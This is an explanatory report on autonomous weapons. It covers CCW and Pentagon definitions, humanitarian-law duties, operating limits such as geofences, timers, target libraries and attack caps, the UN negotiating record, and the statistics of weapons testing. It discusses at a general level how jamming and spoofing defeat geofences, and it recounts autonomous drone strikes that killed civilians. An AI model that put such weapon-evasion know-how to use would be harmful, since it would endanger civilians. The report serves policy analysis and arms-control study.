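# Four safeguards for autonomous weapons: tested environments, human control points, public rules of engagement and post-engagement review

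## Autonomous weapons and the four safeguards

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone launches it or switches it on. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement, sound or radio signals, and it attacks when the readings match its target profile, the set of readings it treats as indicating a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the user therefore cannot know beforehand which person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

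An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. Mines are autonomous, and so are some of the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radars, dates from the early 1990s. According to the ICRC, until recently militaries mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a supervisor who could step in. Militaries are now relaxing these limits. In 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous drone attack, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

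Four safeguards could keep autonomous weapons under control. Commanders can confine a weapon to its tested environment, the range of places, weather, targets and enemy behaviour in which testers have measured its performance. They can set human control points, steps in an attack that may not go ahead until an identified person approves them. A government can publish its rules of engagement, the orders on when, where, against whom and with what force its military may use weapons. The military can also keep an engagement log of what the weapon sensed, computed and did, so that a post-engagement review can establish what happened and what must change.

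### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, because an operator steers it and decides when it fires. A weapon that needs a person's approval for each shot is not autonomous either, even if software handles much of the rest of the process. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact without further orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* uses the raid to show how much autonomy a weapon can have while a person still chooses its targets.

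Decision-support systems only sort intelligence and recommend targets; a person then orders the attack with a separate weapon. The ICRC leaves these systems out of its definition of autonomous weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that the draft under discussion at the UN would not cover them either. Some participants argued that they raise similar concerns and pointed to Israel's reported use of them in Gaza.

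It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a weapon is fully autonomous. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had engaged retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. A definition of autonomous weapons therefore has to specify whether it is based on a weapon's capabilities or on what its users allow it to do.

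The states that discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, chose to characterize them by capability. Their expert group adopted its wording by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of talks. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, quotes the key paragraph, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that has the capability to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

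Shortly before the group adopted the text, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the group's understanding of it on record. In the United Nations transcript, he explains that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them. A missile built to wreck vehicles is covered if it can kill the people inside. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a sentence from earlier drafting that took the same approach, under which a system stays within the characterisation even when a particular use of it kills nobody.

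The Chair also dealt with weapons whose users specify targets in advance. A weapon falls outside the characterisation if the staff planning the attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. It falls within the characterisation if they have named only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to that class and which to attack.

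The final text's phrase for components "operating together" may cover more than the negotiators meant. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination. That wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair held that the new wording means the same, but the EJIL: Talk! post expresses doubt. In a network where one sensor detects a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and the nearest launcher fires, the parts that make up "the weapon" change from one attack to the next. States might then have to put ordinary sensors through a weapons review, the legal check that a state makes of a new or changed weapon. Recommendation software could also count as part of the weapon if its output went straight to a launcher and not to a person.

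The American definition is older and usually leads to the same classification. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override and weapons that use non-lethal force. The directive does not apply to mines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

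The word "intended" is the main difference from the CCW text. A drone like the Altius, which can complete an attack alone but is fielded under a rule that an operator must approve each attack, could count as semi-autonomous under US policy and still fall within the characterisation agreed in the CCW text.

Neither text specifies how long a group of targets still counts as a "specific group". Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that anyone selected those targets. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and Just Security called for the update to resolve this question.

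### An invented example: the radar-hunting drone

Analysts in this field often reason from invented cases. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) is a catalogue of them, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The case below is also invented, though the Harpy, a real weapon, has a similar function.

An army wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars before its own aircraft cross the front. It launches a drone carrying several small missiles to search a 10 km by 10 km area for the radars, which are mounted on trucks. The target profile requires both a radio emission of the kind the enemy's radars give off and a camera image of a truck with a raised antenna. When both match, the drone fires a missile and resumes its search, until it runs out of missiles or time. Soldiers operate each radar from inside or beside the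 truck. The area also contains a village and a road with civilian traffic, and enemy jamming may cut the drone's radio link at any point.

This is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. The commander has named a type of target, the drone's software picks the individual trucks, and the missiles can kill the crews. If the commander's staff had instead found three particular radar trucks on reconnaissance images and sent the drone to destroy them, the Pentagon would class the drone as semi-autonomous, and the CCW characterisation, as the Chair reads it, would not cover that use.

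### An attack, stage by stage

The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* quotes an ICRC definition that divides a weapon's work into searching, detecting, identifying, tracking, selecting and attacking. For the safeguards, it helps to merge some of these steps and add two that involve people, approval before the strike and assessment after it.

| Stage | In the radar example | Safeguard that acts here |
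|---|---|---|
| Finding | Sensors pick up a radio emission somewhere in the 100 square kilometres | Tested environments: limits on area and time, set before launch |
| Identifying | Software compares the emission and the camera image with the target profile | Tested environments: error rates are known only for conditions in which someone has measured them |
| Selecting | Software picks which matching truck to attack first | Rules of engagement: orders on which kinds of target are permitted, and where |
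| Approving | A person agrees to this attack, or nobody does | Human control point |
| Striking | The missile flies to the truck | Human control point, if a link still lets a supervisor call the attack off |
| Assessing | The army finds out what the missile hit | Post-engagement review, working from the engagement log |

In a fully autonomous attack, no one approves the target after the drone finds it. A person decides at launch, before the drone has found a truck, and has to rely on what they know about the area instead of seeing the target. This is why the safeguards that act before launch matter so much once jamming cuts the link to the operator.

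Although the review comes last, the log matters at every stage. If recording starts when the missile leaves the drone, reviewers cannot tell from it why the software mistook a truck for a radar. Unlike everything else in the table, publishing the rules of engagement changes nothing inside the weapon. Instead, it makes commanders write limits they can defend in public and lets outsiders compare an attack with the published orders.

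### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought, including who and what may be attacked. Three of its duties apply to every engagement (an attack by a weapon on a target).

Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Suppose a weather service has parked a radar truck near the village. The truck has a raised antenna and emits radio pulses, but it is still a civilian object, so the drone may not attack it.

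Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An enemy radar parked beside a crowded market is a lawful target, but destroying it there may be unlawful.

The duty of precautions requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be wrong. If a commander hears that families will be leaving a village by road that afternoon, they should delay the launch or exclude the road from the weapon's search area.

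All three depend on circumstances, which change after launch. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and cannot hand them to a machine. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike or when, the ICRC concludes that the user must judge beforehand every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. For the radar drone, that means any truck that might drive anywhere in 100 square kilometres during the flight. Nobody can do this for a large area, a long flight and a loose target profile, but it becomes more plausible with tight operating limits (restrictions on area, time, target type and number of attacks).

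The type of target also matters. A military radar is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, meaning that it is one wherever it stands. A house, a fuel tank or an ordinary truck becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, which a sensor can seldom establish. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) therefore proposed that a treaty should limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and ban those designed or used to target people. The radar drone is thus close to the easiest case, and any problems that arise with it will be worse in other cases.

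### The harms the safeguards are meant to reduce

The first concern is attacks on civilians, and there is now a documented case. In July 2026 a Russian drone about the size of a model aeroplane, steered by experimental AI on a commercially available Nvidia chip, killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it was flying with no link to an operator. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. On that account, the drone hit an obstacle on the way to its target rather than mistaking people for tanks. This was a failure of navigation in a built-up area, which even a perfect target profile would not have prevented. The most relevant safeguards are testing and limits on where the weapon may fly.

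The same faults can make a weapon attack its own side. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers any use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, including friendly troops and civilians. The directive lists software errors, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes of failure. In the radar example, if both armies own the same model of radar, an allied unit that drives into the search area and switches its set on matches the target profile exactly.

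An unintended engagement can also widen a war. If the drone strays over a border and destroys a neutral country's radar, or kills soldiers an hour after a ceasefire has begun, the government that was attacked cannot tell from the damage whether the cause was a software fault or an order. It may have little time to find out before it responds. The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons, though the concern rests more on this kind of reasoning than on recorded incidents.

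Finally, there are deaths for which nobody is held responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators had selected a category of target but no specific victim. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact is unlikely to be prosecuted. Other lawyers think existing law is enough, because whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for what follows, including for taking too few precautions. The disagreement is partly about evidence. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify afterwards what a jammed drone detected or targeted behind enemy lines. Yet investigators in Zaporizhzhia established, without Russian cooperation, which chip the drone carried and that it had no operator link. Investigators could learn much more from a log held by the attacking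 army, if that army were willing to share it.

Some governments doubt that autonomy makes these harms more likely. Russia told the other CCW states in September 2026 that such weapons have advantages for complying with humanitarian law, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

### Where the four safeguards come from

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly these four safeguards together. The closest match is the set of elements that the CCW group adopted along with its characterisation. They cover the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. A week later, in den Bosch summarised them at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations transcribed under the title *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

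The idea of tested environments comes from military engineering. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and weapons that complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. The ICRC supports similar limits on legal grounds, since a commander can foresee the possible strikes only if there are few of them. The idea of human control points grew out of the long debate in the CCW over how much control people must keep.

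Post-engagement review grew out of engineers' need for data from the field and the demand that someone be held responsible for each death. The directive addresses the first by providing for data collection after a weapon enters service, and for new tests when the weapon or its surroundings change. On responsibility, *Statement on Box V* (2026), from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed draft wording under which responsibility cannot pass to machines. It added that accountability means little unless people have meaningful control of the weapon.

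Public rules of engagement have the least precedent of the four safeguards. The directive requires American personnel to follow the applicable rules of engagement and to train with them in mind, but it does not require anyone to publish them, and In den Bosch's summary does not mention publication either. The idea comes more from general demands for openness about how states use force than from any work on autonomous weapons, and militaries ordinarily keep such orders secret.

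## Limiting where, when and against what a weapon may be used

The user of an autonomous weapon cannot choose the exact target or time of each attack, but can restrict what the weapon will come across. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC study, divides the controls into limits on the weapon itself (its targets, area, running time and effects), control of its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out, and supervision by a person. Unlike most of the other controls, supervision needs a working radio link.

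Operating limits also keep a weapon in the environment it was tested in. If testers flew the radar drone only over farmland in clear weather, the commander can limit the search area to farmland and set the timer to run out before fog arrives.

### How the limits work and what defeats them

A geofence is a boundary outside which the weapon may not fire. The weapon stores the boundary as a list of coordinates, and its computer repeatedly compares them with the weapon's estimated position. That estimate usually comes from satellite navigation, whose signals are so faint on arrival that a modest transmitter on the ground can jam them. Spoofing is worse than jamming here, because the receiver accepts a false position and the weapon then applies the boundary to the wrong area.

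Designers can add inertial sensors, which calculate position from the weapon's own movements, or a camera that matches the ground with a stored map. Inertial estimates drift by roughly 2 km an hour in good aircraft units and by much more in the cheap sensors of small drones. The staff can allow for this, but it reduces the area the weapon can use. If the radar drone's position may be wrong by 1 km, they have to draw the fence 1 km inside the permitted area on every side, which shrinks the 10 km by 10 km square to 8 km by 8 km and leaves 64 of its 100 square kilometres.

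Even a geofence that works perfectly covers a fixed area, and troops may enter that area after launch. If the commander's own infantry advance 3 km into the search area during the flight, the reason for choosing that area no longer holds. The staff can send a new boundary if the drone has a radio link; otherwise, they have to wait for its search time to run out.

A time limit is the hardest for an enemy to interfere with, because a clock needs no outside signal. When the timer runs out, the weapon flies home, lands, disarms its fuze or destroys itself. Any of these can fail, and a drone that comes down with a live warhead is as dangerous as an unexploded shell. A more common weakness is that the timer starts at launch, while the information behind the attack starts to age when somebody collects it. If the photograph used to plan a 30-minute flight is three hours old at launch, a convoy of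 families has had three and a half hours to arrive by the end of the flight.

A longer delay after launch also enlarges the area a weapon may have to search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to where the target ship was expected to be. If it found nothing, it searched the area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. A ship doing 30 knots can cover 28 km in half an hour, so it may be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is four times as large.

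To limit the type of target, designers give the weapon a target library, a set of signatures of permitted targets. In the American weapons that CNAS describes, the software does not attack anything outside the library. But a signature describes an object, not who owns it or what they are doing with it, so an ally's radar of the same model also matches, as does a good decoy. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, explains in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that software trained on images sorts them without understanding them, and can make mistakes that no person would.

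The enemy can exploit a narrow library of target profiles too. A radar crew that switches off its transmitter no longer matches a profile that requires a radio emission. The attacking army will then be tempted to accept the camera image alone, which would make more civilian trucks match the profile.

The number of warheads on board is the simplest cap on the number of attacks. Software can set a lower one, for example by making the drone stop attacking after two missiles until a person authorises more. At a UN session in September 2026, transcribed as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate recommended such a cap as a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. A cap doesn't make any single attack more accurate, but it limits the damage from a mistake, whatever the cause. Caps work badly for swarms. Forty drones with one warhead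 each can make forty attacks, and a lower cap for the whole swarm requires the drones to keep a shared count by radio. Under jamming, the only dependable way to reduce the number of attacks the swarm can make is to launch fewer armed drones.

People have to make sure that civilians are absent, because no device on the weapon can guarantee it. They can choose open sea or desert, evacuate a village or close a road, and they then have to watch the approaches. A car at 60 km an hour crosses the radar drone's search area in ten minutes, so a road that was empty at launch may be busy before the drone arrives. Warnings help, but civilians who stay behind keep their legal protection, and the commander cannot plan as if they had left. A camera that detects people and blocks the attack would add some protection, though it would also make errors.

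### The radar drone in numbers

Suppose the 10 km by 10 km search area contains 200 civilian trucks, and the software has a 0.1% chance of mistaking any one of them for a radar during a flight. Suppose also that this error rate, which testers measured elsewhere, holds in the area. The software would then make an average of 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 false matches per flight, or one every five flights. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, on a single flight, and 86% over ten flights with different traffic each time.

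If the commander cuts the area to 5 km by 5 km and the density of trucks is the same, the drone meets 50 trucks. The expected number of false matches falls to 0.05, and the chance of at least one to about 5%. This reduces the overall risk only if the army leaves the rest of the ground alone, because four flights over four adjoining squares bring the expected number back to 0.2. The benefit of a small area is that the staff can leave out the village and the road, and can check the area again before each launch.

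Duration matters because more trucks can enter the area during a longer flight. If another 100 trucks drive into the original area every hour, a two-hour flight exposes 400 trucks to the drone, and the expectation doubles to 0.4.

All these probabilities assume that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one truck makes a mistake about the next no more likely. Real errors tend to cluster, since trucks of the same make look alike and fog affects every image. In an extreme case, the software works perfectly on 999 flights and on the thousandth takes every truck for a radar. The expected number of false matches is still 0.2 per flight, and the chance of any false match drops from 18% to 0.1%, but on the bad flight the drone fires at civilian trucks until it has no missiles left. This drone has the same average error rate as one that makes occasional single mistakes, and a cap on attacks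 protects against both kinds of failure.

### Weapons that stayed inside narrow limits, and weapons that did not

American designers faced the same problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when they developed a small flying munition called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres. At the truck density and error rate in the example, a search of that size would produce 0.32 false matches per flight. According to CNAS, the weapon passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and on longer missions. A data link would have let an operator confirm targets, but it would also have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

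The weapons that did enter service had much tighter limits, or surroundings that made wide ones safe.

| Weapon | Where it operates | What it may attack | Civilians nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR, a US mine fielded in 1979 | A fixed position in deep water | Submarines | None |
| Patriot and Aegis air defences in automatic mode | Airspace around a defended site or ship | Incoming aircraft and missiles | Sometimes airliners |
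| LOCAAS, never fielded | A search area of about 160 square kilometres | Vehicles in its target library | Possible |
| Swarm near Bakhmut, 2024 | A chosen area at the front | Everything there, by a drone maker's description | Not known |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A city | Propane tanks at a petrol station | Many |

One strong limit may make up for a weak one, as with the CAPTOR mine. A mine may wait a long time for its target, but CAPTOR's sonar ignored surface ships, no civilians travelled at the depth where it attacked submarines, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. Air defences depend more on limits on target type and on supervision. Few civilian objects fly at a warship the way an anti-ship missile does, and the crew can quickly take back control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

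Still, civilian aircraft can fly near warships. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes this to overloaded human commanders and argues that better automation might have prevented it. That may be right, but the case also shows that the safety record of such defences depends heavily on the traffic around them.

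The CBU-105, an American bomb used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operated in conditions closer to an open battlefield. It released 40 submunitions, each of which picked out its own armoured vehicle. The Pentagon regards this as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles. A single bomb was best suited to an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. Radar-hunting drones such as the Harpy search more than a thousand times as much ground, and nobody has cleared it of civilians. The main protection for those civilians is that few civilian devices transmit like an air-defence radar.

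In Ukraine, armies have used autonomous weapons with far fewer of these limits. The drone maker who described the method used near Bakhmut mentioned no restriction except the chosen area. That restriction is enough only if everyone in the area is an enemy soldier who is still fighting. Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, carried less risk of hitting anyone else because operators selected aircraft on military airfields. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was limited to a narrow type of target, but its operators sent it into a city.

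These few documented cases cannot establish how often armies in Ukraine set tighter limits. But the front combines heavy jamming, moving troops and civilians who have not left, the conditions under which a geofence fails. A commander whose piloted drones lose their signal every day has a much stronger reason to accept the risk than Pentagon leaders had when they gave up LOCAAS in peacetime.

### The limits in the UN text

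By December 2025 the CCW expert group (the GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on most of these limits. Box III of its *Rolling text* (2025) lists them among the measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control. Paragraph 7B calls for limits on an operation's types of target, duration and area, and on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. Under paragraph 7E, states should keep the weapons within "a defined perimeter" and "restrict their use to military objects". Paragraph 7D calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

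These paragraphs contain no figures and, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out in the September debate, set no maximum area or running time. A state that let its drones search 5,000 square kilometres for a week would still have limited both.

The restriction to military objects disappeared first. "Military objects" is not a standard legal term (treaties refer to "military objectives"), but the restriction would at least have excluded people as targets, and the ICRC treats it as a restriction to objects that are military by nature. In August 2026, the ICRC objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the restriction was missing from the draft report circulated in July. That draft had four control measures, down from five in the December text, so the perimeter seems to have been removed as well, leaving only the mention of geographical scope.

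The Chair's proposals for the last week of talks then dropped the cap on the number of engagements but kept the limits on target types, duration and geographical scope. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. Nigeria called the cap "a concrete and important operational safeguard". The ICRC also asked for the cap to be restored and said Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had done the same.

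On 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He said that one control measure, apparently the one on limits, judging by its place in the list, essentially followed the group's 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises that report as recommending limits on target types, duration and the scope of operations, with no cap on the number of attacks. The Chair moved further negotiation of these paragraphs to an informal session that evening. The group adopted its report the next day, and the transcripts do not show whether the cap had been restored by then.

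Other cuts weakened the basis for any limit. A limit on area is worth little if the weapon doesn't reliably stay inside it, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists predictability and reliability among the terms cut from the adopted text. It also names Russia and the United States among the states that pressed for changes. According to the UN transcript of a meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

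States also disagreed about how binding the list was. The ICRC considered every measure on it necessary, though the details vary from case to case. Canada didn't regard the measures as obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for use in some circumstances. Pakistan objected to letting states pick from them as if from a menu. Norway praised the Chair's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped the states agree, but it lets each keep its own reading.

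States also disagreed about weapons that change their own limits. Under paragraph 7C of the December text, a system may not significantly alter its mission parameters without human intervention. Israel proposed to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on the last day that it understood the corresponding paragraph to permit autonomous functions within parameters authorised by a person, including for navigation and self-protection. That reading is harmless if it only lets a drone fly around a storm. But if it also lets a drone extend its search because it has found nothing, the commander no longer knows which area to check for civilians.

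### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC wants to restore the restriction on target type and tighten it to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It argues that other objects can lose their military status between launch and strike, which a tank seldom does. Suppose an army hires a civilian bus to carry soldiers. While they are on board, the bus is a military objective because of its use. An hour later it is taking children to school and is a civilian object again, but its target profile is the same.

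The rule would have forbidden the Zaporizhzhia attack, since a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. It would not prevent the false matches in the radar example, because those 200 trucks were never lawful targets and the drone attacks one only if its software mistakes it for something else. The rule deals with objects whose status changes, but reducing recognition errors requires better sensors, smaller areas and less civilian traffic.

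Several states oppose going beyond existing law. Humanitarian law already allows attacks on a bridge, a van full of ammunition or a house used as a headquarters, if the attacker meets the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Israel holds that these rules are sufficient for weapons with any degree of autonomy. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The ICRC acknowledges that its proposals would add to existing law, and says that a text that only restates it would leave out important protections for civilians.

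The restriction would also have a military drawback, and it would affect some forces more than others. An army with tanks and radars would be exposed to autonomous attack, while an armed group that moves in pickup trucks mostly would not. An army could try to avoid such attacks by moving its supplies in civilian vans, which would put other vans at risk from every kind of weapon. The restriction would prohibit only autonomous attacks on these vans, so a person could still identify one, confirm what it was carrying and order a strike. The drawback is therefore greatest where jamming or distance makes this impossible, which is also where the attacker is least able to discover that a van's use has changed.

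### Weapons that target people

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that a person can trigger by presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profile represents people in any other way. The ban would still allow the radar drone, even though its missiles can kill the crew, because its profile describes a truck and an antenna. It would prohibit a drone that searched for human body heat, even on a battlefield with no civilians.

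The main reason is that a person's legal status can change faster than an object's, often without a sign a sensor could detect. An attacker may not target soldiers who are surrendering or are out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. A wounded soldier and one taking cover may both be lying still with a rifle beside them. A force also may not fight on the basis that it will leave no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. A weapon that attacks every human shape in an area and cannot recognise surrender comes close to doing this. Fighters are also hard to recognise in the first place. Grounded Curiosity's article notes that in modern wars they often wear no uniform and live among civilians.

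The ICRC is also worried about the use of these weapons outside war. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon triggered by human presence does not make that judgement. The ICRC notes that armed groups and states have acquired, modified and misused other weapons, and it warns of criminal and terrorist use. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wants a ban on anti-personnel systems, but notes that the expert group was not discussing the question.

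A serious argument against a ban is that people make these mistakes too. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and human operators made most of the errors. If software recognised targets better than tired and frightened soldiers do, a ban could lead to more deaths, but the evidence doesn't establish that it does. The paper predicts that AI will improve identification "in certain domains, such as air defense and air combat", where the targets are machines with distinctive signatures. Software with no power to fire could also warn a soldier that the figure on the screen may be a civilian.

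A ban would cover some uses that look much safer than a street battle, such as an automatic gun guarding a fenced and mined strip of border that no civilian has any reason to enter. The ICRC, however, finds it hard to picture a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. Refugees and deserters are among the people most likely to cross the strip unexpectedly, and the gun's target profile would match both.

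## What testing can show about a weapon before use

Operating limits can keep a weapon in its tested environment, but this helps only if the tests were reliable. The 0.1% error rate in the radar example was an assumption. An army would have to measure the real rate, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the trials.

The United States has published its testing rules for autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense must test every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, however it is purchased. Commanders must then use the weapons in a manner consistent with that testing. A commander who sent a drone into a city after it had been tested only over farmland would violate Pentagon policy, even if the target was lawful.

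### From requirements to retesting

Testers need a requirement specific enough for a weapon to fail it. "Recognises radars reliably" is too vague. "On farmland, by day, with visibility above 5 km, mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000 for a radar" is testable, and it also specifies the tested environment. The directive contains no such figures. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and its stated aim is an acceptable level of unintended engagements, not the lowest possible one. Somebody has to decide what level is acceptable for each weapon, preferably before the trials, so that disappointing results don't influence the decision.

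The developers then run the software in simulation, where they can fly it for almost no money and without risk of hurting anyone. They can put a civilian truck behind a hedge at dusk, change the angle of its antenna a thousand times and see which angles cause the software to misclassify it as a radar.

Range trials use the real drone, real trucks and real weather. Engineers first check whether the weapon meets its technical specifications, a stage the Pentagon calls developmental testing. In operational testing, soldiers use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, considers operational testing especially important because it assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat. For example, a drone that performs perfectly for its designers may do worse when a tired soldier types in the coordinates of the search area.

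Some of these trials need a team to play the enemy, which jams the radio link, switches off its own radars, sets out decoys and tries to break into the software. The directive requires both trials against an adaptive enemy and repeated cyber tests. The opposing team must be free to do things the developers haven't prepared for, because a scripted trial only shows that the weapon can handle the tactics in the script.

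Lawyers use test results when they review whether a new weapon is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons anyway. In a traditional review, lawyers ask whether a weapon is banned or inherently indiscriminate, and leave the choice of targets to the commander. If the weapon selects its own targets, they must also ask whether its users can respect distinction and proportionality, which they can't answer without error rates. No treaty specifies an acceptable error rate. Some lawyers propose that the weapon should do at least as well as a trained person.

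The radar drone would also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that the trials assessed its performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action. The directive exempts some weapons from these reviews, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles attacking a crewed ship. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for other weapons. The waiver does not cover the testing section, so the tests remain compulsory, but the three officials no longer have to check them.

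Whenever the software changes, testers check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states. Suppose a drone can search, confirm a target, attack or fly home, and an update adds a state in which it circles a suspicious truck and waits. The testers must find out how the drone behaves while it waits, and whether it still flies home when its time limit expires. If the update changes how the weapon moves between states, the Pentagon may require new operational tests of the whole system.

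An update that improves a weapon's average accuracy can also make the weapon harder to use. If the old version misidentifies ten trucks in a library of 3,000 images and the new one misidentifies six, five of which the old version got right, crews who had learned which trucks confuse the drone won't know about those five new errors. Retesting on this scale takes time, and developers change software quickly. In an American programme that flew a modified F-16 under AI control, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight.

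### How many trials it takes

If a weapon's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%.

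To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 0.1%, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,740 trials in total. A weapon that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A weapon with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. Developers therefore have to build a weapon far more reliable than the standard requires or plan many more trials.

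In the radar example, each civilian truck the drone passes could count as one trial, so a flight over the 10 km by 10 km area would provide 200 trials.

| Error rate per truck | False matches per flight | Trucks to pass without an error | Flights needed if every truck counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 299 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 2,995 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 29,956 | 150 |
| 0.0005% | 0.001 | 599,145 | 2,996 |

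Fifteen flights may be manageable, but a commander who would accept only one false match in 1,000 flights needs the standard in the last row. At three flights a day, those trials would take more than two and a half years.

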